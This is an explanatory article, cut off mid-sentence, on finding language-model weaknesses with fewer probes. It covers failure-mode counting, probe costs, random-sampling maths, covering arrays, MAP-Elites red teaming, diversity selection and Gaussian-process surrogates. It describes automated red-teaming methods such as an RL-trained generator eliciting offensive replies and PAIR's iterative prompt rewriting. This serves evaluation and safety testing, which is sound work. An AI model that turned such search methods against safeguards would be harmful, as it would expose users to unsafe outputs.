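# Finding a model's weaknesses with fewer generated tests and fewer rounds of probing

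## What does it cost to find a model's weaknesses?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Developers test these models before and after release by asking them questions and scoring the answers. For years people wrote most of the questions by hand. Researchers now often have a second language model write them, which produces far more tests than a team of people could write. But automated tests still cost money and take time, and most reveal no weakness because the tested model answers correctly. Researchers are therefore interested in methods that find more weaknesses with fewer tests and less waiting.

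### The testing loop

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic procedure in three steps. A *generator*, the model that writes test cases, produces a question. The *target model*, the model being tested for weaknesses, answers it. A *judge* decides whether the answer is a failure. The judge can be a person, another model or a short program. Perez and colleagues used a simple text-matching rule to catch a chatbot giving out telephone numbers.

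A *probe* is one test case run on the target model and scored. A *round* is one cycle in which the evaluator gets results back and uses them to choose the next batch of probes. The *budget* is the number of probes, rounds or dollars the evaluator may use.

Suppose the target model answers questions for a travel agency. A customer asks how many nights lie between 28 February and 2 March 2028, and the model replies "two". The right answer is three, since 2028 is a leap year. That wrong answer is a *failure case*. Now suppose the model makes the same mistake with a car rental and a library loan over those dates. Leaving out 29 February is then a *failure mode*, or weakness, which is a recurring pattern of failure cases that share a cause.

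The three questions had different subjects, but the errors had the same cause. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which divides a budget between new topics and known weak spots, defines a failure mode by how the model fails as well as by what the question is about. This matters for the budget because a developer learns almost nothing from a tenth leap-year error.

A *failure rate* is the share of probes that the model fails, and it is meaningful only for a named set of tests. The travel model might fail on 0.1% of customers' questions but 90% of questions about late February in leap years. *Coverage* is how much of the relevant range of inputs or behaviours a set of tests reaches.

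### Any failure, many failures, or a rate

Evaluators who run this loop want different things from it, and a method that is good for one purpose can be poor for another.

Sometimes an evaluator needs to find only one failure. If a developer has promised that a model never reveals customers' addresses, a single revealed address shows that the promise was broken. The evaluator can therefore favor some kinds of test as heavily as they like and stop at the first failure.

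To find many distinct failure modes, a search must leave a weak spot once it has enough examples and look elsewhere, including in places nobody has listed. Drawing on their work at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, measure kinds of harm that people have already defined. When a new model has new abilities, the Microsoft team first explores what could go wrong, then builds probes to measure it.

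Estimating a failure rate calls for probes that represent ordinary use, or at least a known correction for the ways in which they don't. An evaluator who picks questions because they look likely to fail will get a rate that is far too high. The difference shows up clearly in the notation of Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*. Let $f(x)$ be the severity of the target model's error on input $x$, and let $p(x)$ describe how often each input occurs. The average score and the region of failures are then

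$$S = \int f(x)\,p(x)\,dx \qquad\text{and}\qquad X_\lambda = \{x : f(x) \ge \lambda\},$$

where $\lambda$ is the severity at which an error counts as a failure. The frequency $p(x)$ appears in the first expression and is absent from the second. A failure belongs to the region however rarely anyone types the question. ProEval pursues both with one *surrogate model*, a cheap statistical model that predicts whether the target model will fail a test not yet run, but it needs a separate *acquisition rule*, the formula that picks the next probe, for each.

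### The price of a probe

If $N$ is the number of probes, the bill is

$$\text{cost} = N \times (c_{\text{write}} + c_{\text{answer}} + c_{\text{judge}}).$$

The cost of putting a test to a model varies enormously. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 16,564 short calls to eight models cost $5.35, or about three hundredths of a cent per call. Tests that a generator writes and checks with web searches or code cost more. Huang and colleagues put each PROBELLM test at roughly five to ten cents. Each test used 2,900 to 5,700 tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill), of which judging took about 800 to 1,650. Writing a question on a new topic used around three times as many tokens on tools as writing a variant of an old question.

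Prices jump again when the target model is an *agent*, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a file editor. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, cost $715 to $935 for three leading models in June 2026, or $1.43 to $1.87 per task. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports a mean cost of $3.90 to $89.90 per task, depending on the model, for long research and engineering tasks.

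Judging is often a small part of the cost, but it can cost more than the work being judged. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce a published machine-learning paper. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists $400 per paper for the agent's attempt and $66 for grading by a small model. Grading with a larger model would cost about $830, about twice as much as the attempt. Tests of conversation add another expense. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, needs a simulated caller as well as the agent and the judge. The caller makes up its lines during the call, so its cost counts as part of writing the test.

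The same target model may pass a test on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a careful evaluator runs each test several times, which multiplies these costs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that repeating every run to get eight attempts would raise the total to roughly $320,000.

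Finding weaknesses takes less work if you run fewer probes or do less in each one. EarlyEval shortens probes by stopping an agent's run once a small statistical model can predict the outcome with high confidence. On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 26% of the steps and changed agents' measured success rates by an average of 1.1 percentage points. Stopping runs early doesn't change $N$, so in principle the savings multiply with those from a better search.

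Counts of probes and rounds are a safer basis for comparing methods than dollar figures, which go out of date quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, though an evaluator who always tests the newest and largest model won't get the full saving.

### Fewer probes or fewer rounds

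Money depends on the number of probes. Waiting depends mostly on the number of rounds, because probes within a round can run side by side while the next round can't start until the results are in:

$$\text{time} \approx R \times t_{\text{round}},$$

with $R$ the number of rounds and $t_{\text{round}}$ the time from sending out a batch to having its verdicts.

Suppose each probe costs $2 and takes an hour. Running 1,000 probes in a single batch costs $2,000 and takes about an hour, provided the evaluator has the computing capacity to run them all at once. A plan that finds the same weaknesses with 200 probes, chosen five at a time, costs only $400 but takes 40 hours.

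A single agent run can realistically take an hour. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), where agents prepared neuroscience data for reuse, a typical run lasted between 25 and 66 minutes depending on the set-up. In one set-up, a typical run took 56 minutes, but times ranged from 36 to 350 minutes. Such long runs especially slow down methods with many rounds, because each round ends only when its slowest probe finishes.

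Probing can still take hours when probes run in parallel. The experiment that cost $5.35 took about 9.3 hours, even with the calls spread over six providers' services. EVA-Bench requires 1,875 conversations per model at four to five minutes each, which would take about 140 hours if run one after another.

The number of rounds an evaluator needs depends partly on the goal. When the goal is to estimate an average score, Huang and colleagues' ProEval chooses probes without using the scores already observed, so an evaluator can select a whole batch in advance. A search that follows up on failures must find some before it can choose the follow-up probes.

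### What random sampling achieves

The simplest method is to draw all the test cases at random from a fixed source in one round. Its performance is the baseline that any more sophisticated method has to beat.

Let $p$ be the failure rate on that source. If the probes are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all pass is $(1-p)^n$, and therefore

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

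At a failure rate of $p$, finding the first failure takes $1/p$ probes on average, or 100 probes when the rate is 1%. The average is a poor guide to planning, however, because 100 probes have only a 63% chance of finding a failure. For a 95% chance, the evaluator needs $n \ge \ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 \approx 298.1$, so 299 probes. These would cost roughly $430 to $560 at the SWE-bench prices above, and nearly $27,000 at $89.90 each. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the same 95% chance requires 2,995 probes.

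Finding distinct failure modes takes longer, because random probes keep landing on modes that the evaluator has already seen. If mode $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the source, the expected number of modes found is

$$E[\text{modes found}] = \sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right].$$

If a model has ten failure modes that don't overlap, and each occurs on 0.1% of probes, the overall failure rate is again 1%. A thousand random probes produce about ten failures, but these cover about 6.3 of the ten modes because some are repeats. Finding the first mode takes 100 probes on average, and finding all ten takes 2,929.

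Assuming ten equally common modes is optimistic. If one mode instead accounts for 0.91% of the source and the other nine for 0.01% each, the overall failure rate is still 1%, and the first failure still takes 100 probes on average.

| Random probes | Failure cases expected | Modes found, ten equally common | Modes found, one common and nine rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
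| 3,000 | 30 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

In the uneven case, 10,000 probes find a hundred failures but miss about a third of the failure modes. Much of the room for improvement over random sampling is probably here.

These calculations also assume a perfect judge. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of good answers as failures, then 1,000 probes at a true failure rate of 1% give ten real failures and about ten false ones.

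### Measuring whether a search is efficient

Studies of search methods mostly report one of these numbers:

- *Failure rate among probes*: the share of the probes chosen by the method that fail. It is easy to compute, and a method can push it up by asking the same successful question over and over.
- *Samples to first failure*: how many probes the method uses before it finds anything. This suits an evaluator who needs only one failure.
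- *Distinct failure modes at a fixed budget*: how many different weaknesses the method finds with, say, 1,000 probes. It comes closest to what a developer wants to know, but it requires someone to decide which failures belong together.

Huang and colleagues suggest a variant of the last measure in the PROBELLM paper. It adds up the failure cases in each mode, counting each mode only up to a cap. With a cap of three, ten failures in a single mode score 3, and ten spread evenly over five modes score 10.

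A method's measured success can also depend heavily on how failures are counted. The same paper tests PAIR, an earlier method that rewrites a prompt repeatedly until the target model fails. On questions based on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, PAIR had a final success rate of 99%, but only 35% of the questions it generated drew a wrong answer. The 99% figure leaves out the questions the model answered correctly along the way, which the evaluator also has to generate and test.

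The experiment by Perez and colleagues shows the conflict between yardsticks on a large scale. They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, and also used Gopher to generate the questions. Given only the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, Gopher wrote half a million different ones. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive language, judged the chatbot's replies and flagged 3.7% of them. That made 18,444 failures, or one for every 27 probes.

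The researchers wanted so many questions partly because a generator favours some subjects, and a rare one may turn up only after many questions have been generated. The large set of replies was also useful for finding passages copied from Gopher's training text. The researchers found 1,709 in the same half-million replies, without generating any new questions or answers.

They then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. In the most aggressive setting, over 40% of its questions drew such replies, an elevenfold increase in that rate. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because the generator mostly asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. A milder setting, which penalised the generator more for departing from its original behaviour, roughly matched paid human testers in both the difficulty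 and the variety of its questions.

It is hard to say how many distinct failure modes either version found. Perez and colleagues sorted the failures from the unguided run into 100 groups using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts and lie close together when the texts are similar. But they chose the number of groups beforehand and grouped the questions by wording, so 100 is not a count of weaknesses.

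Half a million unguided probes would cost $25,000 to $50,000 at five to ten cents each, and more than $700,000 if each cost as much as a software-repair task.

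## How can a small set of generated tests cover more behaviour?

An evaluator can prevent much of the repetition seen in the Gopher experiment by deciding what the tests should cover and how they should differ before the target model answers any of them. The evaluator can then send the whole set in one round.

### Why a generator repeats itself

A language model asked to "write a hard question" produces a probable one. If the evaluator repeats the request in a new conversation, the model has no record of its first reply, so it draws from the same distribution again and often writes a similar question.

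Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured the effect by requesting 200 batches of five exam questions in introductory biology and computer science. The first 30 or so batches were varied, but 34% of the questions in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The rate depended heavily on the subject. It was 8.4% for creative-writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging.

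Switching to a different generator may help less than hoped. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), six models did a word task meant to measure divergent thinking. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up a quarter of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words in all three model families.

### Topic first, question second

The usual remedy is to choose the topic separately and have the generator write only the question. Suppose the travel agency's model has to handle 20 topics, and an unguided generator writes 62% of its questions about flight delays and 2% about each of the other 19. Fifty questions will include about 31 on delays and miss about seven topics. If the evaluator instead names each topic in turn when requesting questions, fifty questions cover all 20 topics, with two or three on each.

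*Topic entropy* puts a number on this. If $p_k$ is the share of tests on topic $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

The unguided generator's output has an entropy of 1.78. Since $e^{1.78}$ is about 6, the output is about as varied as an even spread over six topics. An even spread over all 20 topics would give the maximum entropy, $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$.

A model often writes the list too. *NodeSyn* (2026) describes a system that turns a concept or policy into a three-level tree of topics before it writes any test. In *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026), a model first proposes the ways in which the data could vary, and each of these becomes its own tree. If a tree lacks a branch, no test will cover it, and each further level of detail is another chance to leave something out. Trees also cope badly with items that belong in two places, a weakness that *CircuitSynth*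 (2026) points out in an earlier method. Huang and colleagues use the topic-first approach within ProEval to keep the generator from settling on a single failure mode as it follows up known failures.

Lingo and Chhajer let the list grow during generation instead. Before each batch, their program rewrites the request to include the ten most recent ideas, five ideas from crowded areas and the categories with the fewest entries. In one packaging run, their full method ended with 18 clusters of ideas, compared with 9 when they only removed duplicates and 2 when they did nothing. This comparison is weak evidence, because doing nothing gave 2, 14 and 17 clusters in three runs and did better than the full method under a looser definition of a cluster. The category labels were also untidy, since the model invented 707 different ones.

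### Nine tests in place of 81

A list of topics doesn't specify a test's other properties, such as language and length, which software testers call *factors*. The travel model might handle Spanish and long emails, yet fail on long emails in Spanish. Four factors with three values each give $3^4 = 81$ combinations, so testing all of them on 50 topics would take 4,050 probes.

A *covering array* is a much smaller set of tests in which every value of one factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. For four factors with three values, nine tests are enough:

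1. Number the values of each factor 0, 1 and 2.
2. Write down all nine combinations of the first two factors, $a$ and $b$.
3. Set the third factor to the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by 3.
4. Set the fourth factor to the remainder when $a+2b$ is divided by 3.

For the travel model, this gives:

| Test | Task | Language | Length | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | count nights | English | one line | formal |
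| 2 | count nights | Spanish | paragraph | misspelt |
| 3 | count nights | Hindi | long email | casual |
| 4 | add up prices | English | paragraph | casual |
| 5 | add up prices | Spanish | long email | formal |
| 6 | add up prices | Hindi | one line | misspelt |
| 7 | convert times | English | long email | misspelt |
| 8 | convert times | Spanish | one line | casual |
| 9 | convert times | Hindi | paragraph | formal |

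Spanish, for example, appears in tests 2, 5 and 8, once with each task, each length and each style. Each test contains six pairs of values, and the nine tests together cover all 54 possible pairs exactly once. No smaller set could cover them all, because task and language alone have nine combinations. Nine tests drawn at random would cover about 65% of the pairs on average.

The 50 topics now need 450 probes. Real factors rarely have equal numbers of values, and some combinations are impossible, but standard software can build arrays for those cases. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 34 permitted combinations of operating system, browser, network and database. Nine tests again cover all the permitted pairs.

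The guarantee covers only pairs of values. The nine tests contain 36 of the 108 possible triples, so a failure that needs three particular values has a one-in-three chance of turning up.

### Do most failures need only a few factors?

Covering arrays are efficient if most failures depend on one or two values. Qin and colleagues cite analyses of fault reports for conventional software in which tests of all pairs of values could detect over 70% of faults, and tests of all triples about 90%. But a fault in conventional software usually shows up whenever the triggering values occur together. A language model may fail on one long Spanish email and pass on the next, so testing a pair of values once can miss a real weakness.

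Wan and Wang (2026) checked the assumption in *M3-Test* by running every combination. They took 1,500 questions about photographs and degraded the photographs in five ways, such as blur, and the wording in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. Each question therefore had 20 altered photographs, 20 altered wordings and 400 combinations of the two. Four models gave 2.6 million answers.

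Testing one change at a time can miss failures that appear when changes are combined. Wan and Wang looked at questions that two Qwen models answered correctly in the original form and in all 40 versions with a single change. Qwen2.5-VL got 29% of these questions wrong in at least one version that combined changes, and Qwen3-VL got 26% wrong, although only about 0.5% and 0.4% of their answers to the combined versions were wrong. Most of these failures were real, since about 90% recurred on a second run, while fewer than 1% of comparable passes turned into failures.

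Wan and Wang then asked how many of the affected questions an evaluator would find with only 25 joint tests per question.

| Choice of the 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for pairs (average of 64 arrays) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from three other models | 80% | 80% |

The arrays beat random choice, but even the best of the 64 did worse than starting with the strongest changes. This is because Wan and Wang treated the kind of change and its strength as separate factors, making four in all. An array of 25 tests then includes blur with keyboard errors only once, at one of the 16 possible combinations of strengths. Many failures occurred only at particular strengths, so they depended on all four factors. Treating "blur at strength 3" as a single value would fix this, but covering all pairs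 would then take all 400 tests.

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva, Hartung and Koliousis, 2026) reports a more favourable result for low-order tests. Its method runs every test with at most two changes and predicts the rest. Three kinds of change at six levels each, counting "no change" as a level, give 216 combinations. The method runs 91 of these and predicts the 125 that combine all three changes.

If the changes acted independently, a model that keeps 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy under three separate changes would keep $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 50.4\%$ under all three. Since changes often interact, Arif and colleagues train a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, on the results of the simpler tests to predict accuracy on the more complex ones. Across four image tasks and one language task, more than 90% of the predictions were within ten percentage points of the measured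 accuracy, and the error for groups of tests was generally below seven points. The method needed 58% fewer model calls than testing everything. Stopping each test once its score settled increased the reduction to between 62% and 83% on the image tasks.

These findings are compatible because TestifAI predicts accuracy averaged over a whole dataset, while Wan and Wang looked for individual questions that a model fails. A joint failure rate of 0.5% would be too small to detect when predictions are off by a few percentage points. An evaluator who wants to know roughly how much accuracy falls when several difficulties coincide can therefore run far fewer tests by testing pairs. For finding rare failures, pairs are a reasonable starting point when nothing better is known. Both studies used fairly small models and surface changes such as blur and misspelling, so interactions between, say, topic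 and language may not behave the same way.

### Keeping the best test in every cell

A covering array spreads tests over known factors but doesn't try to make the tests hard. A search that only maximises difficulty does nothing to spread them out. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a single score can keep selecting one effective family of tests, such as the Gopher generator's questions about being invisible.

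*Quality-diversity search* looks for hard tests and keeps them varied. Its best-known form, MAP-Elites, works like this:

1. The evaluator picks two or more traits, such as topic and style, and draws a grid with a cell for each combination.
2. The program takes a stored test, and a generator rewrites it.
3. The target model answers the new test and a judge scores the result.
4. The new test goes into the cell that matches its traits if that cell is empty or if it beats the test already there.

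A very hard test can therefore replace only the test already in its own cell. Although the grid is fixed before any results come in, filling it takes many rounds, so this method saves probes but takes longer.

Samvelyan and colleagues brought the idea to safety testing in 2024 with Rainbow Teaming, which used a language model to rewrite tests. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a judge compares each new test with the old one instead of scoring them separately, and a filter rejects rewrites that are too similar to their parent. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a successor, reports that keeping only one test per cell limited variety in the original and that the pairwise comparisons were inefficient. Other successors added numerical scores or a memory of earlier versions. *Incremental Speciation* drops the grid and groups tests by the similarity of their text, so the evaluator doesn't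 have to choose traits in advance.

The method also works for ordinary prompts. *Diverse Prompts* (2025) used MAP-Elites to search for prompts that help a model do well, sorting them by traits such as the number of worked examples. The search filled over 60% of the grid with good prompts in 21 of 28 runs, compared with 6 for random search. On one logic task, though, good prompts filled only 20% of the grid, because only prompts without worked examples did well. So a search may leave some cells empty because there is nothing to find in them.

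A full grid can also overstate how varied the tests are, because two cells can hold nearly the same test under different labels. *T-MAP* (2026) cautions that the share of filled cells is not a definitive measure of diversity.

### Choosing a varied subset

Writing a short question is often far cheaper than running it. Lingo and Chhajer generated 1,000 candidates for about $0.50, roughly a third of what it costs to run one software-repair task. So it can make sense to write many more tests than you can afford to run, and run only a varied selection.

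The simplest filter removes near-duplicates. It converts each candidate to an embedding and computes its *cosine similarity* to every test already accepted. This similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lingo and Chhajer rejected any candidate with a similarity above 0.85. With the threshold at 0.80, their filter rejected 131 of 1,000 packaging ideas. At 0.95 it rejected only one, and some repetition returned. Filtering alone can waste many candidates. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the generator, it rejected 30%, but steering the requests towards neglected categories cut that to 11%.

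*Determinantal selection* judges a set as a whole. Let $V_S$ be a table with one row per test in the set $S$, each row holding that test's embedding. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, define the set's *geometric diversity* as

$$G(S) = \det\!\left(V_S V_S^{\mathsf T}\right).$$

This is the square of the volume that the embeddings span. For two embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, it equals $1-c^2$, which is 1 if the tests are unrelated, 0.28 at a similarity of 0.85 and 0 if they are identical. In a larger set, a test adds little volume if its embedding is close to a combination of the others, even if it isn't close to any single one.

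For large sets the determinant becomes too big or too small for a computer to handle, so programs use its logarithm. Dividing by the number of tests $n$ gives a *log-determinant diversity* that makes sets of different sizes easier to compare:

$$D(S) = \frac{1}{n}\log\det\!\left(V_S V_S^{\mathsf T}\right).$$

A program can build a set greedily by adding whichever candidate raises the logarithm most. It can also draw sets at random with probability proportional to $G(S)$, which is called a determinantal point process. In either case the set can't have more tests than an embedding has numbers, because the volume of a larger set is zero. One of the embeddings that Lingo and Chhajer used has 384 numbers.

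Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether varied sets find more faults. They drew random sets of 100 to 1,000 images, ran them through image classifiers and counted distinct faults by grouping similar misclassified images. To check the groups, they retrained two classifiers on most of one group at a time. The retrained classifiers got 67% and 69% of that group's remaining images right, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other groups, so the groups corresponded roughly to separate causes. On handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs, the rank correlation between geometric diversity and the number of faults ranged from 0.25 to 0.39. More varied sets had a consistent but small advantage, and most of the difference between sets came from something else.

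Embedding similarity can also be a poor guide to whether two tests reveal the same error. "How many nights from 28 February to 2 March 2027?" and the same question for 2028 are almost identical as text, so a filter would probably discard one, but only the 2028 question reveals the leap-year error. The hotel, car and library questions from the earlier example look different but fail for the same reason.

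### The fewest tests that separate known faults

For computer programs, it is possible to work out how many tests are needed once the faults are known. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, collected wrong answers to programming-contest problems and recorded which tests each one failed. They give this small example, where 1 means that the program fails the test:

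| Wrong program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Programs B and C fail the same tests, so there are three patterns of failure. The column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2, so it adds no information. The *rank* of a table is the number of columns left after removing, one at a time, each column that the remaining ones can reproduce by adding and subtracting multiples. This table has rank three, and tests 1, 2 and 4 are enough to catch every wrong program and tell the three patterns apart.

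A number of tests equal to the rank is always enough, because two programs that agree on the remaining columns must agree on all of them. A smaller set may be enough for a narrower purpose. For example, tests 3 and 4 alone catch all four programs, but they can't distinguish A from B.

Luo and colleagues used the rank to decide how many wrong programs to keep for each problem, then searched for a selection whose failures overlapped as little as possible. The rank was below 20 for most problems. This left 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of the original submissions. The best combination of model and test-writing method caught only 63% of them. On a sample of 100 problems, one method caught nearly all the wrong programs in the full collection but little more than half of the selected ones. The full collection contained so many copies of common errors that a method could score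 well without finding the rare ones.

Rank suits contest programs because they give the same result each time. A language model's answers vary between runs, so one chance failure can make a row look like a new pattern. An evaluator would need to run the tests repeatedly before trusting the count.

### When higher coverage finds no more defects

Every method so far uses spread as a stand-in for finding weaknesses, and one such stand-in has already failed. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed judging tests by *neuron coverage*, the share of a neural network's internal units that at least one test activates above a threshold. This measure was modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of 89 studies by Guo, Tao and colleagues, notes that this work assumes higher coverage makes errors more likely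 to surface, and lists the link between coverage and exposing errors as an open problem.

The evidence for that link is poor. *D-Score* (2023) summarises earlier evaluations in which higher neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated one of the studies critical of coverage and again found that searches guided by coverage uncovered fewer defects than searches that followed the model's gradients, which indicate how to change an input to cause an error. In coverage's favour, they also found that retraining on the gradient method's examples did not repair the defects that the coverage method had uncovered, so the two methods were finding different defects.

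Those studies mostly concerned image models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly and added either 5,000 slightly altered copies that it still got right or 5,000 that it now got wrong. The copies that caused errors raised coverage by only about 0.3% more than the harmless ones, so coverage hardly responded to errors. In most set-ups, it did correlate with simple variety in the inputs, such as how many categories they came from.

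A fair argument for covering topics and factors is that they mean something to the evaluator, whereas a count of active neurons doesn't. For conventional software, Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 sets of tests and found that the share of value combinations covered predicts how many faults a set detects. But the M³-Test arrays did worse than a simple rule about strength, even though they covered every pair of values.

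Wan and Wang therefore score a set of tests by the failures it exposes, reporting both the share of affected questions it finds and the share of questions that pass the set but fail elsewhere in the full library. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in all 25 of the strongest joint tests, it answered 14% incorrectly in some other joint version. For Qwen3-VL the figure was 11%.

Scoring this way requires a library of tests that somebody has already run. Wan and Wang estimate that building one from other models' answers takes 327,000 to 420,000 calls. Testing a new model on 300 questions then takes 10,000 to 13,000 calls. The method therefore makes sense mainly for a developer who already has full results from earlier models.

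## Can known failures predict where the next one lies?

In Wan and Wang's photograph experiment, an order of tests learned from three other models found 80% of the affected questions, while covering arrays found just over half. Past results were a better guide than even spacing. A surrogate model uses past results to choose every probe. It starts with a prediction for each untested question and updates all the predictions whenever the target model answers one.

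### How one failure changes the forecast for another

The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*. For each question, it stores a predicted score, where 1 means failure and 0 means a pass, and a variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. For each pair of questions, it stores a covariance, which measures how strongly their results vary together.

Suppose 100 earlier models have answered a hotel question and a car-rental question, both about nights that include 29 February. Ten models failed the hotel question, ten failed the car question, and seven failed both. Each question then has a predicted score of 0.1 and a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Their covariance is $0.07 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.06$. A model's answers vary between runs, so the evaluator allows for a noise variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.01.

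The target model now fails the hotel question, $h$. The prediction for the car question, $c$, becomes

$$\mu'(c) = \mu(c) + \frac{k(c,h)}{k(h,h)+\sigma^2}\,\bigl(y_h-\mu(h)\bigr) = 0.1 + \frac{0.06}{0.10}\,(1-0.1) = 0.64,$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted score, $k$ the covariance and $y_h$ the observed score. The variance of the car question becomes

$$k'(c,c) = k(c,c) - \frac{k(c,h)^2}{k(h,h)+\sigma^2} = 0.09 - \frac{0.0036}{0.10} = 0.054.$$

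Without noise, the formula would give exactly 0.7, because seven of the ten models that failed the hotel question also failed the car question. The noise term lowers this to 0.64 to allow for the chance that the hotel failure was a fluke. A pass on the hotel question would have lowered the car prediction only to 0.04, since a pass was likely anyway.

With $t$ results, the same update uses a list $X$ of the tested questions, their scores $\mathbf{y}$ and the table $K$ of covariances between them:

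$$\mu_t(x) = \mu(x) + k(x,X)\,(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\bigl(\mathbf{y}-\mu(X)\bigr),$$

$$k_t(x,x') = k(x,x') - k(x,X)\,(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,k(X,x').$$

The inverted table gives less weight to repeated results, so three failures on nearly identical questions count for little more than one. Inverting the table takes a number of steps proportional to $t^3$, so it is very fast for 100 results but slow for 20,000.

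A Gaussian process treats scores as continuous numbers, so it can predict a failure score below 0 or above 1. Huang and colleagues accept this in ProEval because it keeps the formulas exact. They also tried a version designed for yes-or-no results, but it often did worse.

### Where the covariances come from

ProEval, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, has two ways to fill in the starting values. If $N$ other models have already answered the same questions, it computes them from those models' scores $y_i$:

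$$\hat\mu(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i(x), \qquad \hat k(x,x')=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^N \bigl(y_i(x)-\hat\mu(x)\bigr)\bigl(y_i(x')-\hat\mu(x')\bigr).$$

These formulas prevent the surrogate from predicting a new weakness on any question that every earlier model passed. The predicted score, variance and covariances for such a question are all zero, so ProEval predicts that the target model will pass it too, whatever the results on other questions.

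Nobody has earlier results for a question that a generator wrote a minute ago. In that case ProEval uses embeddings and assumes that questions with similar text have similar results. A standard formula for this is

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding, $\sigma_f^2$ the starting variance and $\ell$ a length that sets how far a result's influence reaches. At a distance of $\ell$ the covariance is 61% of the variance, and at $3\ell$ it is about 1%. ProEval uses a close relative called the Matérn kernel, which allows scores to change more abruptly between neighbours. Huang and colleagues tested it with raw embeddings and with embeddings that a small extra network had adjusted to fit earlier results.

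### The best next probe depends on the goal

Add a third question, about time zones, with the same starting score and variance but no covariance with the other two. After the target model fails the hotel question, the surrogate holds these values:

| Question | Predicted score | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel (already tested) | 0.91 | 0.009 |
| Car rental | 0.64 | 0.054 |
| Time zones | 0.10 | 0.090 |

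An evaluator who wants the average score should test the time-zone question next. One who wants another failure should test the car question.

For the average, ProEval uses *Bayesian quadrature*, which averages the surrogate's predictions over all $M$ questions, including those that the target model never answered:

$$E[S] = \frac1M\sum_{j}\mu_t(x_j), \qquad V[S] = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{j,j'} k_t(x_j,x_{j'}).$$

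The acquisition rule picks the question that would reduce the variance $V[S]$ the most. For a question $x$, the reduction is

$$\frac{\left(\frac1M\sum_j k_t(x,x_j)\right)^2}{k_t(x,x)+\sigma^2}.$$

In the example, $V[S]$ is 0.043 before any test. The hotel question would reduce it by 0.025 and the time-zone question by only 0.009, because the hotel result is also informative about the car question. After the hotel test, the time-zone question would still reduce it by 0.009, and the car question would reduce it by 0.006. This formula doesn't use the observed scores, so the evaluator can choose a whole batch before running any of it.

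In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) had the related goal of separately scoring many named skills, such as integration by parts. They compared two rules for choosing which skill to test. One picks the skill with the largest variance. The other picks the skill whose result would most reduce the average variance over the untested skills.

To find failures, ProEval uses

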